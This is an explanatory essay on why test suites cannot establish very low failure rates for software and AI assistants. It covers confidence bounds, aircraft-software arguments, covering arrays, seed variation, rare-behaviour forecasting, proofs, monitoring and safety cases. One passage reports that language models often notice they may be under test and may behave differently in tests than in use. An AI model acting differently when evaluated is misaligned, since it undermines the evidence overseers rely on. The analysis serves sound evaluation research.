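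After 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.03% at 95% confidence. A service that answers a million requests a day could therefore still give 300 wrong answers a day. The real number may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that. Lowering the limit to one wrong answer a day would take three million clean tests. At ten seconds per reply, a person would need about 8,300 hours to judge them, which is more than four years of full-time work. For a tool that answers only 100 questions a year, 10,000 clean tests would be ample, because the limit would be one wrong answer in about 33 years.

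Each observed failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate, so more trials are needed to show the same limit. For a learned program that controls a simulated walking robot, *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. In the example with 10,000 tests, one failure raises the limit from 300 wrong answers a day to about 470, and two raise it to about 630.

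The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that the oracle catches every failure. If the tester makes 10,000 messages by rewording 30 customer requests, the effective *n* for predicting how the assistant will handle other requests is closer to 30 than to 10,000. If the judge notices only 80% of wrong answers, the limit rises to 3/(0.8*n*), or 375 a day. The tests set no limit on any kind of wrong answer that the judge never notices.

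### The argument about aircraft software

Software engineers worked out the consequences for critical systems in the early 1990s. Civil aircraft had to have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an engineer can conclude after running a program for *t*₀ hours without a failure. If the engineer knows nothing else about the program, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is

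*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours of testing without failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of running another 9,000. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. Ten thousand copies running side by side would take 114 years to produce one failure, and a single failure is too little evidence for a reliable estimate. Engineers would also have to check the outputs, which often makes a test much slower than normal operation.

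Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command-and-control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. Reliability improved less than fourfold, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Frequent faults show up early, so the remaining ones are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation.

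An AI company can run thousands of tests at once, so the years of testing required matter less than they did for aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheaper and faster computers make very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then becomes whether the engineers can trust the test software and the oracle. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its makers can feasibly collect.

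### Why a covering array does not earn the 3/*n* bound

The 3/*n* rule applies to messages drawn from real use, whereas a tester chooses the rows of a covering array for variety. The support assistant's 12 rows have 30 messages each, or 360 in total. Even if all 360 pass, the tester cannot use the rule to conclude that the failure rate in real use is below 3/360, or 0.83%.

Three of the 12 rows contain an English message. One has no image but a broken order tool, and the other two have a working tool but include an image. No row therefore combines an English message, no image and a working tool, which is probably the most common case in a shop with mostly English-speaking customers. Suppose 70% of real messages are of this kind, and the assistant gets 2% of them wrong because it mixes up the day and the month in delivery dates. It then mishandles 1.4% of all messages despite its perfect test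 score.

An array of strength 3 would include this combination, but it would still give too little weight to common messages. Suppose the tester runs 30 messages for each of the 648 possible combinations, 19,440 in all, and every one passes. If those messages had come from real use, the tester could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.015%. But if a single combination makes up 40% of real traffic, the tester has only 30 messages of that kind. The assistant could still fail on nearly 10% of such messages in real use, or nearly 4% of all traffic. This upper limit on the failure rate is about 250 times higher than the one from the same number of real messages.

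*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing, in which testers look for faults wherever they expect them, from operational testing, in which they run the software on the inputs it will get in use. Covering arrays are a form of debug testing. Only operational testing supports a defensible estimate of reliability, and it tends to reveal first the faults users would encounter most often, whereas a debug tester may spend weeks on faults that hardly ever occur.

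However, Frankl and colleagues measure a fault's importance only by how often it causes failures, ignoring how severe the failures are. A pedestrian detector's failures on rainy nights may be rare but matter more than all its other failures. For rare catastrophes, Hamlet and Taylor regard testing by classes as the only way to find the fault before it does harm. A team needs both class-based and operational tests, but should calculate its failure rate only from the operational ones.

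Stress tests do not give a reliability figure either. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes will carry 20, so an engineer can test it above its normal load and trust it at lower loads. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity, and they see stress testing mainly as an aid to debugging. Trained models can lack it too, since some questions in Wan and Wang's experiment passed every full-strength test but failed a milder one.

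Even operational test results apply only to the kind of traffic the tests were sampled from. Littlewood and Strigini describe how the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. If the shop starts selling in Poland, its tester needs a new sample of messages.

Language models often consider that they may be under test, which complicates testing them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one leading model remarked on this so often that an outside evaluator declined to judge its alignment. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes the risk that such a model will behave differently in a test than in use. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

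### Equal scores, different models

A test result applies only to the trained copy of the model that was tested. Training usually starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order, and developers control both with a number called the random seed. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same pictures with the same code, changing only the seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, by repeating the last stage of its training from different random starting points.

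The table gives the copies' average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points. All rows except the first and last use strongly altered versions of the ordinary test pictures.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
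| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in varied settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures, but their scores vary more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures. If those scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies are about 11 points apart. Copies with almost equal accuracy can also give different answers. On average, two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary pictures and 51% of the pictures of objects in varied settings.

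D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Training on ordinary images doesn't determine how a model handles pixelated ones, so that depends on the random seed used in training. Other defects would probably appear whatever the seed. One skin-cancer classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots in its training images.

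Choosing the copy with the highest ordinary score doesn't help much, because that score was only weakly correlated with the scores on altered pictures. Scores on one kind of alteration were also only weakly correlated with scores on another. So two copies may both pass a suite that tests pixelation, contrast and blur but not fog, and still perform differently on foggy pictures.

The same paper's medical results are less dramatic but closer to real use. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Ten copies of a model for skin conditions varied in accuracy within some skin types, but chance could explain most of this.

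Developers should therefore repeat the stress tests after every retraining, even if they have changed neither the data nor the code. They can seldom afford to train a large language model many times to measure how much the results vary. D'Amour and colleagues did so with BERT, which is small by today's standards. They trained it five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times, and the 100 resulting copies differed in how far they relied on gender stereotypes.

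### A suite that developers have already used

Developers usually run a suite, fix whatever failed and run it again until nothing fails. Hamlet and Taylor observe that once developers have corrected the faults a test was meant to find, there is no reason to think the test has any further significance. Suppose the support assistant gets 12 of 360 messages wrong, and a developer adds an instruction to the system prompt for each of the 12. All 360 messages pass on the next run. If each instruction helps only with its own message, customers still get wrong answers about 3.3% of the time.

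A weaker form of this happens when developers choose between versions. Suppose they try 20 versions of a prompt that are each correct 80% of the time, and score each version on 500 messages. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the best of the 20 will score about 83%, and the developers will think they have found an improvement.

Developers can get a fair estimate of the failure rate from messages they have never seen, but each sample works only once, because it becomes part of the old suite after they fix the failures it reveals. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault worse than the one it removes, so the count of clean tests has to start again after each change. In Claude Code, for example, one added line in the prompt lowered quality. If a company changes the prompt every week, last week's 10,000 clean tests do not put an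 upper limit on this week's failure rate.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The 3/*n* rule uses only whether each test passed, so a test that the model nearly failed counts the same as any other pass. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each test by estimating the probability that the model gives a bad reply to that query, which it calls the query's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate this by sampling many replies to the same query. For one specific bad reply, the tester can calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model gives to each token.

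The forecast relies on a regularity among the most dangerous queries. The highest elicitation probability in a sample rises as the sample grows, and its logarithm tends to shrink by the same factor each time the number of queries is ten times larger. With invented numbers:

| Queries | Highest chance of a bad reply | As a power of ten | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 10^−3 | Measured |
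| 1,000 | 1% | 10^−2 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 10^−1.33 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | 10^−0.89 | Forecast |

Each exponent is two-thirds of the one above it. Jones and colleagues apply a transformation that makes this pattern straight, then fit a line to the ten highest values in the sample.

They tried the method on queries that ask for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes, the method underestimated the most dangerous query's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more harmful error here because they give developers false reassurance.

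A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than a thousandfold increase in queries, because checking larger ones was impractical, whereas a large service receives billions of queries. They also assume that later queries will resemble the sample, but attackers can change their methods. The method can show that a known kind of failure is likely to occur in use, but it cannot reveal a kind that nobody listed beforehand.

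### Proofs and their scope

Unlike a test suite, a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Proofs of robustness for neural networks usually show that no change to the pixels of one particular image, up to a given size, will change the network's answer. Suppose that in a tiny network the right answer leads by 3*a* − 2*b* points, where *a* and *b* are the brightness of two pixels. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5, the lead is 1.4. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, the worst case is 3 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the right answer stays ahead. If each may change by up to 0.3, the worst case is −0.1, so some changes within that limit make the network answer wrongly.

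Real networks have many layers, and the calculation soon becomes either very slow or so cautious that it proves nothing. The result also applies only to that picture and that kind of change, and it doesn't establish that the original answer was right. It covers rain or an unusual coat only if the engineer can describe them as a precise mathematical change to the pixels. For a support assistant, nobody has a formula for a good reply, so there is no general statement to prove.

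Littlewood and Strigini object more broadly that a proof applies to a formal description, which the actual product may not match. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold on a chip that rounds its numbers. A proof that assumes the compiler is correct would not have caught the compiler error at Anthropic. In 2011 they accepted that the tools for such proofs had improved, but complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

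Proofs are more useful for the simple software around a model. An engineer can prove, for example, that a shop's refund software never pays back more than the customer spent, whatever request the assistant sends.

### Watching the system in use

Monitoring after release provides evidence from real use, which a covering array lacks. A company can first give a new version to 1% of its users. For a service with a million requests a day, that means 10,000 real requests on the first day. If 0.03% of requests fail, about three of these will fail, and the chance of at least one failure is 95%. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic, which could warn a company before the first bad reply.

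A person or an automatic judge still has to recognise the failures. Suppose an automatic judge catches 80% of wrong replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of good ones. If 300 of a million daily replies are wrong, it flags 240 of them along with about 5,000 good replies, so fewer than one flag in 20 is correct. Staff who review the flags may soon stop looking closely. Monitoring also finds most failures only after they have reached a user. A company can accept that for a clumsy reply about a parcel, but not for a car that fails to detect a pedestrian.

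### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. It can combine test results with proofs, monitoring plans and the record of earlier products. According to *EvalDetectBench*, evaluations are the main evidence in AI companies' safety cases, so any weakness in the tests affects the whole argument.

Adding other evidence gives only limited help. Littlewood and Strigini consider a company whose method has produced *n* products, all successful. If an observer knows nothing else, the chance that the next product will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 11/12 after ten successes. A long test of the new product without failures raises the observer's confidence further, but not dramatically.

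A safety case can support a stronger claim if the system's design changes what the tests have to show. Suppose the support assistant only proposes refunds, and a separate check examines each proposal before the shop pays. If up to 300 proposals a day are wrong and the check misses 1% of them, at most three wrong refunds a day get through. This calculation assumes that the check is no more likely to fail when the assistant has failed. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which different teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but much less than if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. If the check misses half of the assistant's mistakes, up to 150 wrong refunds a day get through. A fixed limit on refunds or a comparison with the order record is therefore a better check than a second language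 model that reads the same confusing message.

When all the evidence together cannot show that a system meets its requirement, Littlewood and Strigini see three honest options. The owners can keep the system out of use, use it while admitting limited confidence, or set a less strict requirement, at least early in the system's life. Littlewood and Strigini treat the choice as a social and political decision about how much risk is acceptable, and object to hiding it behind technical evidence that is too weak to show the requirement is met.
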